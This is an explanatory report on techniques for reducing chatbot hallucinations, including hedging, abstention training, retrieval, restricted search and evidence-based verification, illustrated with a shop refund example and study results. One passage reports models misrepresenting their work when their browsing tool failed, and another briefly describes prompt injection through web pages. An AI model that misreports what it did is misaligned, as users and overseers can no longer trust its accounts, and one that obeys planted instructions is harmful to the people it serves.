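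A model's stated confidence can closely match its accuracy without helping a customer decide which answers to check. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that is right 60% of the time could attach "60% sure" to every answer.

Yona and colleagues propose a stricter goal, faithful uncertainty, as part of metacognition, a model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty and act on it. The model should sound confident if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and hedge if it might well give a different one. A chatbot that answers 30, 60 and 14 days on different attempts should sound unsure. They argue that this is achievable because it depends only on the model's internal state, not on whether its answer is true. Hedging would also preserve correct answers that a chatbot would withhold under a policy of declining.

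This proposal has the same weakness as filters that compare repeated samples. A model that gives 90 days every time would be faithfully confident and still wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can correct. They don't count honestly hedged errors as hallucinations, so a model's hallucination rate could fall sharply while it gave as many wrong answers as before. Studies of hedging therefore need to report both the hallucination rate and the number of wrong answers.

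Whether hedging makes an error less harmful depends on how readers respond to the hedge. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

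*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People who read the model's normal explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, people judged its overall accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

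These results are more encouraging than the earlier finding by Warren and colleagues that confidence ratings had only small effects on how people judged a chatbot. This may be partly because "I'm not sure" is easier to understand than a percentage, which some users misread. A hedge is more useful to the customer with the kettle if it gives her a way to act on the doubt, such as a link to the policy or an offer to ask the shop's staff.

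### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train a model to admit uncertainty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most points. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, while the reward for "I don't know" varied between experiments. The table shows the results for Qwen-3-4B on medical exam questions with four possible answers, along with the threshold from the formula above.

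| Points for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

The results differ in the direction the formula predicts. In the first row, even a blind guess among four options reaches the 25% threshold, so declining is never better than answering, and the model never declined.

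Before this training, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong when it had to answer. When it was told to answer only if certain and given "I don't know" as an extra option, it got 65% right and 27% wrong. The instruction alone prevented about five wrong answers per 100 questions and lost two right ones. Training with the highest reward prevented 22 wrong answers and lost nearly 20 right ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by up to ten points.

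The same rewards had different effects on a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B. With a reward of +0.3 for declining, it declined every medical question. With a reward of −0.25, it never declined open-ended mathematics problems. Jha and colleagues explain that the untrained model almost never said "I don't know" on these problems, so the training had no such answers to reward. When they first trained it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the correct answers, and then used reinforcement learning, it declined 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and right answers from 46% to 35%.

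Each training run took about 24 hours, while a developer can rewrite an instruction in a minute and test it the same day. Training for other goals can also make a model decline less often. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average on questions that called for it. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had made one of them, s1.1, more accurate.

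## Retrieving sources before the model answers

Retrieval gives a chatbot documents to read before it answers. These documents can supply facts, such as a company's refund period, while an instruction to be honest can only stop the chatbot from guessing. How much retrieval reduces hallucination depends on which documents the software finds and how closely the model follows them.

### From a document to a cited answer

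In the usual design, the shop's software runs the first two steps below in advance and the others for every question. An error at any step can put a wrong refund period in the reply.

1. Split the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words. Suppose one page has the heading "Orders placed before January" above a 60-day refund rule. If the software cuts the page just below the heading, the passage gives 60 days with no sign that the rule covers only old orders.
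2. Convert each passage into an embedding, the list of numbers that some filters also use to compare texts. The 60-day and 30-day rules get very similar ones.
3. Convert the customer's question in the same way and search for the passages with the closest embeddings. If she only writes "Can I still send it back?", the search may find the page on delivery.
4. Rank the results and keep the best few. If the current policy comes sixth and the software keeps five passages, the model never receives it.
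5. Insert these passages into the model's input, usually with an instruction to answer only from them. The 60-day and 30-day rules may arrive together, and then the model has to choose.
6. Write the answer and cite the passages. The model may ignore them and write 90 days. It may also give the right period but add that she needs a receipt, and cite a page that doesn't mention receipts.

Many systems measure closeness in the third step by cosine similarity. For a question with embedding **q** and a passage with embedding **d**:

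similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the customer's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy: 60 days | (0.70, 0.71) | 0.99 |
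| Current policy: 30 days | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| Delivery times | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.60 |

The search correctly ranks both refund rules above the delivery page, but it puts the old rule first because the calculation doesn't account for which rule is in force. A system that keeps only the top passage would give the model the old rule.

Some systems find sources in other ways. If the shop knows the order number, its software can look up the exact policy for that order and skip the similarity search. A chatbot with web search writes its own query, opens some of the results and may search again. This gives it access to far more material, but nobody has checked most of it.

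### A curated website compared with Google

In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) tested how much the choice of source matters. They asked six chatbots 62 Japanese-language questions about cancer. The public information site of Japan's National Cancer Center covered 31 of the questions. The other 31 were based on topics that people had raised on Yahoo! Answers but the site didn't cover.

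The six chatbots used either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. One pair retrieved pages from the Center's site, another used the top ten Google results, and the third had no retrieval. The standard prompt included an instruction to admit not knowing an answer. One researcher classified the answers and consulted a cancer physician about unclear ones. The researchers counted invented names, incorrect information and unsupported claims that could cause medical harm as hallucinations.

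| Chatbot | Questions answered | Answers with hallucinations | Share of all 62 questions | Share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Center's site | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, Google | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5, Center's site | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5, no retrieval | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

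The last column isn't in the paper, but it shows a smaller benefit from Google results. With GPT-4, they cut hallucinations from 37% to 13% of questions, but 27% of the answers the model gave still contained one. Most of the improvement came from the model answering fewer questions.

The result for the curated site is stronger, though it is based on only 22 answers. A chatbot that hallucinated in 13% of its answers would still give 22 in a row without a hallucination about one time in 20.

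Both chatbots that used the Center's site declined all 31 questions that the site didn't cover, which is what the shop would want from a chatbot that hasn't been given a refund policy. The GPT-4 version also declined nine questions that the site covered. Nishisako and colleagues suspect errors in the search or in the way the database stored the pages. The GPT-3.5 version declined only one question that the site covered, but two of its 30 answers contained hallucinations.

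Google's results seem to have helped only with topics that the Center's site also covered. On those topics, 2 of GPT-4's 14 answers (14%) contained hallucinations, compared with 12 of 31 (39%) without retrieval. On the other topics, the figures were 6 of 16 (38%) and 11 of 31 (35%). When asked which mushroom is most effective against cancer, both chatbots that used Google named turkey tail, a claim without evidence. Web pages that promote such remedies are a likely cause, but the researchers didn't check which pages the chatbots had used, so some of the errors may have come from the model itself.

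### Looking up a record instead of searching

A hospital that reviews prescriptions already knows which drugs it needs information about. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used this to retrieve reference text without similarity search. They had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, look for problems in 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital, once using only its training and once with the reference text.

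For the second run, software read the code of each drug on the prescription, found the record with exactly that code and added the drug's official package insert to the model's input. The inserts covered approved uses, doses, contraindications, interactions and precautions for groups such as children. If a code had no matching record, the software would flag the drug for a pharmacist. Two senior pharmacists checked the output of both runs and counted a statement as a hallucination if it contradicted the insert or established clinical guidance.

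In two runs on the same prescriptions, adding the inserts reduced the number with a hallucination from 42 (19.7%) to 10 (4.7%). Hallucinations disappeared from 33 prescriptions, remained in nine and appeared in one that previously had none. The model raised 94 possible problems with the inserts and 101 without them, so it didn't reach the lower rate by declining to answer, as the cancer chatbots partly did.

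Wrong doses and false uses fell from 26 to 2, but invented drug interactions fell only from 16 to 8. The model can copy a dose from one insert, but it has to combine several to judge an interaction. Most of the remaining errors were in prescriptions with more than two drugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model goes beyond the text when the inserts overlap.

The test favoured retrieval because every drug had a matching record and the pharmacists judged the answers largely against the same inserts that the model had received. The model hallucinated less with the inserts, but its judgement was still unreliable. It flagged 15 of the 151 appropriate prescriptions as inappropriate. Pharmacists who worked with its output correctly overruled ten of those flags and accepted the other five.

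With this method, each prescription took 15 to 30 seconds of computing on consumer hardware. Staff also have to keep the records current, but each update means changing only one record. A shop could store its refund rules the same way, with one rule for each product type and order date, as long as the chatbot can identify the order.

### Restricting web search to trusted sites

Most questions don't come with a code to look up. A middle course is to limit web search to approved sites, a practice engineers call whitelisting. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (2025), using 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half asked for facts, and half described a patient.

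Three versions of Perplexity, a chatbot that answers from web searches, each answered every question four times with the whole web available and four times with only the Academy's site and journals. Neurologists who didn't know which setting had produced an answer rated it correct, inaccurate or wrong.

| Perplexity model | Correct, open web | Correct, approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
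| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

Restricting the search helped Sonar, the weakest model, the most. With the open web, Sonar was wrong in about 12% of its answers, and the restriction removed roughly a third of those errors. The two stronger models gave fully correct answers more often, but their error rate hardly changed. Sonar's answers also tended to get lower ratings when they cited a news site, blog or general health portal. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the kind of source made no significant difference, perhaps because a stronger model is better at ignoring a poor page.

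These rates measure correct answers, not hallucinations. An answer that left out part of a recommendation counted as inaccurate even if it invented nothing. Masanneck and colleagues found no meaningful number of invented sources in any setting. The study also did not test a version without retrieval.

The questions also favoured the restriction, since they all came from guidelines that the approved sites publish. In practice, a developer who limits the search doesn't know whether those sites can answer the next question. The shop could safely restrict refund questions to its own policy pages, but if it did the same for a question about limescale, the chatbot might have no source to use.

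### Browsing on and off in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, shows how open web search affects a general chatbot by comparing the same model's answers to the same questions with and without search. The questions came from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or about specific people, places and things, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI's older model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table gives the share of claims that o3 marked as false.

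| Questions | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, specific things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three-quarters of the errors from both models. Biographies are full of arbitrary facts such as dates and awards, which a search can often find. Explanations of general concepts contain fewer such facts, so browsing had less to correct.

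The choice of model mattered even more. On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it.

These questions are easier than what people ask in practice. On a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. It found at least one major error in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's. These figures come from an automated grader that agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI's reviewers concluded it usually found more real errors than the humans did.

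Newer comparisons are scarce. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts modelled on real conversations. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites Mashable's report of the results, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for the thinking version and a lower rate with browsing.

Later reports compare models with each other rather than comparing browsing settings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (all 2026) cover only conversations in which users had flagged an error. These reports can't show whether browsing helps newer models less, perhaps because they know more, or helps them more, perhaps because they search better.

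### Web search on harder questions

Web search comes close to solving hallucination on short factual questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answers 55% of questions correctly without the web and 95.1% with it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report the second figure in *HALLUHARD*. They think models have little room left to improve on the test, since about 3% of its reference answers may be wrong.

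They built a harder one, HalluHard, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. It works as follows.

1. The chatbot answers an opening question, with an instruction to cite a source for its factual claims.
2. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, each with the same instruction.
3. Outside programming, software picks up to five claims from each answer. A judging system searches for the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDF files.
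4. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, if its details are wrong, or if it doesn't support the claim.

For programming, the judge checks the whole answer for packages or functions that don't exist. The table shows the hallucination rates of the two models the researchers tested both with and without web search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
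|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT's by 29%. The rate rose by two or three points in two cases, for GPT on legal questions and for Claude on programming. Chance could explain both rises, since GPT-5.2's legal rate without search was 29%, 34% and 26% at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

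For the questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues separated faulty references from claims that the cited source didn't support.

| Model | Faulty reference | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search cut faulty references by about four-fifths for both models. Unsupported claims fell by 65% for Claude but only 30% for GPT. With search, a reader who follows GPT's citations will nearly always find a real paper, but about half the time the paper won't support what GPT wrote.

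In one example from the study, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper emphasises that the right answers shouldn't change over time.

Part of the reason is that a search often gives the model a paper's title and summary without the full text, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT more often cited research papers, whose details are harder to check without the PDF. GPT's higher rate may therefore reflect its choice of harder sources as well as less careful reading.

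The hallucination rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose specialised questions and counted a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination. This citation rule also makes search look better than it otherwise might, because a model without search has to cite papers from memory. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 97% of references but only 88% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim.

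On the subjects that required citations, models also hallucinated more in later answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. A shop's chatbot that gives the wrong refund period in its first reply may therefore repeat it, even if a later search finds the right page.

In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about obscure artworks and papers and about ones they had invented. The models hallucinated more about the real items and declined more often to answer about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model's training data usually contains a few traces of an obscure item, enough to encourage a guess. A search is therefore most worthwhile for obscure subjects, although it is also least likely to find a good page on them.

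### When the documents are missing or insufficient

Retrieval can make it easier for a model to decline a question when the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer. One of the cancer questions asked for a hospital in a particular district of Sapporo that treats bile duct cancer. With either source, GPT-4 replied that the text had no information about hospitals there. Without retrieval, it listed hospitals, including one that doesn't exist.

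A model won't necessarily say when its search tool has failed. In a test for the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, then counted the responses that misrepresented what the model had done. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained with rewards for admitting that it couldn't complete such tasks. If a shop's search system fails, a model like o3 could invent a policy and present it as something it had looked up.

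Retrieving text that is relevant but incomplete can be worse than retrieving none. A search for a shop's refund deadline might return the passage "Returns are easy. Contact us within the refund period." The passage ranks highly because it is about refunds, but it doesn't give the number of days. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer.

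"Sufficient Context: A New Lens on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems" reports that the leading models of the time usually answered correctly when the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it wasn't. The effect was especially large for Gemma, a small open model from Google, which answered about 10% of questions wrongly with no text and 66% with insufficient text. Having some text seems to have made the model more likely to attempt an answer.

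A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *q* be the share of questions for which the retrieved text is sufficient, *e*₁ the rate of wrong answers on those questions, and *e*₀ the rate on the rest. Then:

overall rate = *q* × *e*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *e*₀

Suppose the shop's search finds sufficient text for 90% of questions, and the model gets 3% of those wrong. If it answers 20% of the remaining questions wrongly and declines to answer the rest, the overall error rate is 4.7%. If it instead answers 60% of those remaining questions wrongly, the rate is 8.7%, and more than two-thirds of the errors come from the 10% of questions without sufficient text. The shop would then gain more from teaching the model to decline than from making it read more accurately.

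Joren and colleagues used one model to judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. Their software combined this judgement with the answering model's confidence to decide whether to deliver the answer. Sufficiency alone would be too strict a test, because a model can sometimes fill gaps in the text correctly from its training. The share of delivered answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10%.

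### When the documents are outdated or in conflict

A document can contain enough information to answer a question, come from a trusted site and still be wrong. Retrieval is hard in law because courts overturn earlier decisions, while the old decisions stay in the database. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which answer from the companies' own legal collections. Some providers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations.

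The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4, a general chatbot, but far more often than their advertising suggested. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it.

In one case, a LexisNexis tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current. The US Supreme Court set out that test in a 1992 decision that it overruled in 2022. The decision is real, authoritative and directly on the topic, so a search is likely to rank it highly.

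The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale if it keeps its 60-day policy online. Restricting the search to the shop's own site doesn't help, because both policies are on it. Retrieving more passages may bring in the current rule, but the model still has to choose between the two. The reliable solution is to give the model only the rule that applies, either by removing old rules from the index or by storing the dates each rule is in force and having the software select the right one for the customer's order date.

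A chatbot that searches the open web may retrieve pages written to mislead. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone places instructions in a page, hoping a chatbot will follow them. In OpenAI's tests of such attacks through search results and other tools, the score for resisting them rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is perfect. A shop that needs only its own policy pages can avoid most of this risk by not letting its chatbot search the web.

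### When the model doesn't follow the text

Even when it has the right passage, the model may contradict it with a 90-day limit that it learned in training. It may also add details that aren't in the passage, such as the receipt that the policy never mentions, or the drug interactions that Qwen3 inferred from inserts that didn't contain them.

Models still make errors when they have the right documents. In earlier work with the neurology study's 130 questions, the best system was GPT-4o with access to only the relevant guidelines. About 87% of its answers were correct, compared with 88% and 89% for the two stronger Perplexity models with approved sites. The rest of its answers were incomplete, inaccurate or wrong. Not all of these were hallucinations, and GPT-4o is an old model, but better search couldn't have corrected them.

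Factual questions were also easier than patient cases for all the Perplexity models. A factual question may need only one sentence from a guideline, while a case requires the model to apply several recommendations to one person. The shop's chatbot faces a similar problem when a customer bought a kettle in a sale, received it two weeks late and has already opened the box. The policy may cover each point separately without stating how they combine, so the model has to work that out. A developer can catch some of the resulting errors by checking the model's draft against the evidence.

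## Checking a draft against evidence and correcting it

An output filter can block a wrong refund period, but the customer still doesn't learn the right one. Verification looks up evidence for the claims in a draft, so it can correct the refund period from 90 days to 30.

*FactCorrector* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a critic model gives feedback on the draft and a refining model uses it to write a new version. The same model can do both jobs. How well this works depends largely on where the critic gets its evidence.

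### The kettle reply, corrected

Suppose the shop's chatbot drafts the reply from the earlier example: "You have 90 days to return your kettle. We'll refund the card you paid with, and you'll need the receipt." This time the software can search the shop's whole website.

1. Extract the claims. The limit is 90 days, the refund goes to the card, and the customer needs a receipt.
2. Write a query for each claim. "How long do customers have to return a kettle?" is better than "Do customers have 90 days to return a kettle?", which may bring up an unrelated page that mentions 90 days.
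3. Fetch sources. The search finds the refund policy and a help page, which states that an order number will do instead of a receipt.
4. Judge each claim. The policy contradicts the 90 days and supports the card. The help page contradicts the need for a receipt.
5. Rewrite the draft. The customer reads, "You have 30 days to return your kettle. We'll refund the card you paid with, and you'll need the receipt or your order number."

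Many systems then check the new version and correct it again if they find another problem. A groundedness check that had only the policy page couldn't have supplied the order number.

### Letting the model question itself

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested checking and correcting a draft without outside evidence. In their example, a chatbot lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago.

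The model writes a draft, turns its claims into questions, answers them and revises the draft. In the joint version, one prompt produces both the questions and the answers, so the model can see its draft while answering and tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. In the factored version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't include the draft. A third version adds a step that compares each answer with the draft.

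The table shows results for biographies by Llama 65B, a model from 2023. The last two columns multiply the averages, so they are approximate.

| Version | Facts per biography | Share supported | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with comparison | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

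The best version halved unsupported facts but lost about half a supported fact per biography. On lists such as the New York politicians, the best version cut wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but also cut correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38.

Self-checking helps because a model can get a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked about it separately. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes/no ones, partly because models tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggested.

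*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the questions and the draft still draw on the same memory. Self-questioning can therefore miss repeated errors, as sampling does. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of this risk in specialised fields such as engineering, where the details are often recent. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that between 9% and 20% of hallucinations by one model, LLaDA-8B, showed no variation across parallel attempts, and concludes that these need retrieval.

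Even in 2023, Perplexity, which searches the web, did better on very rare facts than Chain-of-Verification, in which a model questions its own draft, although Perplexity's overall score was lower. A shop's refund policy is a very rare fact, so self-questioning is unlikely to produce the right refund period.

### Searching the web and editing the draft

*RARR* (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) checks a draft against outside evidence. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) had Google's PaLM model write questions about a draft, then sent each question to Google Search. Software kept the most relevant four-sentence snippet for each question. PaLM then judged whether the snippet conflicted with the draft and, if so, made the smallest edit that would remove the conflict.

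An editing system can ensure that every sentence has support by replacing the whole draft with a retrieved page, but that page might not answer the question. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured whether the edited text kept the original's intent. The table compares RARR with two earlier systems on PaLM's answers to factual questions.

| Editor | Sentences supported, before and after | Edited texts that kept the original intent |
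|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35% → 48% | 16% |
| LaMDA | 18% → 30% | 26% |
| RARR | 35% → 43% | 90% |

EFEC increased support more than RARR did, partly by reducing a whole passage to one sentence. RARR kept far more of the original, but more than half of the sentences still lacked full support after editing, partly because RARR tends to leave a claim in place when it finds no evidence for or against it.

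The researchers' examples also show how outside evidence can introduce errors. A draft correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* ran on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search found a page advertising the series on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV. The page was accurate but about a different period. The shop's verifier could make the same mistake with the outdated policy and wrongly change 30 days to 60. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) adds that relying on one search channel exposes corrections to that channel's gaps and biases.

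Some errors go uncorrected because the system never searches for evidence about them. Gao and colleagues checked 40 drafts and found that RARR's questions covered every aspect of the text in just over 80% of them. If the shop's software extracts the refund period but misses the receipt requirement, the final answer may look verified and still wrongly tell the customer she needs a receipt.

Corrections can also leave a draft inconsistent. In one draft, Homer Simpson had five fingers on each hand and therefore needed only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the five fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. Such dependent claims are common in some models' answers. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), 128 of 600 answers from three models contained a wrong fact followed by at least one further claim based on it. If the kettle draft continued, "You bought it 40 days ago, so you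 have 50 days left," changing 90 to 30 in the first sentence would still leave the "50 days left" wrong.

### Snippets and full documents

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, came out in 2024 with the LongFact questions. It grades answers without editing them, but its first steps are the same as a verifier's. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model splits the answer into self-contained claims. For each claim, it writes five Google queries one at a time, taking earlier results into account, and then judges whether the results support the claim.

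SAFE reads only the snippets that the search returns. This works for facts that an encyclopedia states in one sentence, but the evidence for a technical claim may be in a table or deep in a PDF. SAFE can then reject a true claim because the snippet leaves out the supporting passage, or accept a false one because the snippet is ambiguous.

The judge that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard reads further.

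1. A model extracts claims that come with a cited source.
2. A planning model writes a search query and receives five results. If the evidence isn't sufficient, it refines the query and searches again, up to five times in total.
3. At each step, the software can open about two web pages and one PDF. It uses embeddings to select the most relevant passages, up to roughly 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, the claim goes to a model that can browse the web freely.

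Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours labelling the claims in ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often their labels matched each other, and how often each automatic judge matched the labels they agreed on.

| Comparison | Is the reference sound? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
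| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

With only about 120 claims, the gap between HalluHard's judge and SAFE comes to six or seven claims, so it could be partly chance.

An agreement rate of 88% is good enough for comparing models, because many of the errors affect every model alike. It would be more worrying in a system that corrected live answers. If disagreements were independent, an answer with five claims would have a 48% chance of at least one verdict the students would dispute, or 63% with SAFE.

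False alarms do more harm here than in a filter that only adds a warning, because the software rewrites a true claim. Fan and colleagues don't separate false alarms from misses, but if we assume that the judge gets 12% of true claims and 12% of false claims wrong, then from 90 true claims and 10 false ones it would send about 11 true claims and 9 false ones to be corrected.

Splitting an answer into claims can also cause wrong verdicts. Fan and colleagues judge programming answers whole, because a function the answer itself defines would look invented if the software searched for it separately.

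### Exact lookups, calculations and rules

The software can check some claims against the evidence without a language model. If the customer bought her kettle on 1 March and wants to return it on 10 April, a program can look up the order, count 40 days and compare that with the 30-day limit. It can also insert the correct deadline, 31 March, into the answer.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, another part of Bedrock Guardrails, apply this idea to written policies. The service turns a policy into logical rules, translates the chatbot's answer into the same terms, and tests whether the two are consistent. The logic is exact, but the translation can introduce errors. For example, if the software mistakes the delivery date for the purchase date, it will apply the rules correctly to the wrong date.

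Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, describes a simple lookup check in his system, MedROAD V3, which warns hospital staff when a heart patient may be about to deteriorate. A language model writes each alert in three sentences. Software then extracts every number in the alert and looks for it among the values the model received. If fewer than 90% match, a fixed template replaces the text.

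Boulanger fixed two faults in the first version of this check, which would have made it reject both sample alerts he tried. One alert gave the system's alert threshold correctly, but the threshold wasn't on the list of permitted values. The other repeated the patient's reference code, and the software treated the digits in it as four invented measurements.

A draft with correct numbers can still reach a wrong conclusion. One template alert listed a measurement that lowered the patient's risk as a main reason the risk was high, and it passed because the figures were right. "The limit is 30 days, so you can still return the kettle you bought 40 days ago" would also pass a number check. The shop needs to calculate whether the purchase falls within the limit as well as look up the limit.

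### How often corrections go wrong

Most evaluations of verification assume that the verifier is right. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested that assumption in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and compared them with five passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini had marked as refuted, in up to three rounds.

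The researchers ran the process three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, which gave 1,920 final answers. They reviewed all 606 claims the verifier flagged on its first pass, counting repeats separately, and a doctor confirmed the hallucinations.

| Finding on review | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 |
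| Another source supports the claim and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the verifier's flags were real hallucinations, and it also missed many. The 284 cases came from 59 distinct hallucinations. A single run caught between 36% and 41% of those, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The true detection rates are lower because the 59 include only hallucinations that at least one run flagged.

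Rewriting fixed many of the errors but created others. It corrected 38 of the 59 hallucinations and turned another 8 into weaker but more defensible claims. The verifier had also flagged 75 distinct claims that were correct, and the rewriting model, instructed to fix them, turned 15 into errors. The shop's chatbot might introduce an error this way if its search brought up a 14-day limit for furniture and the verifier applied it to the kettle.

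Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure covers only errors the verifier was still flagging at the end. The doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. That is more than the 284 hallucinations the verifier caught, and roughly one wrong claim for every four answers. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 95 to 963, but the 1.7% clearly understates the errors a reader would meet.

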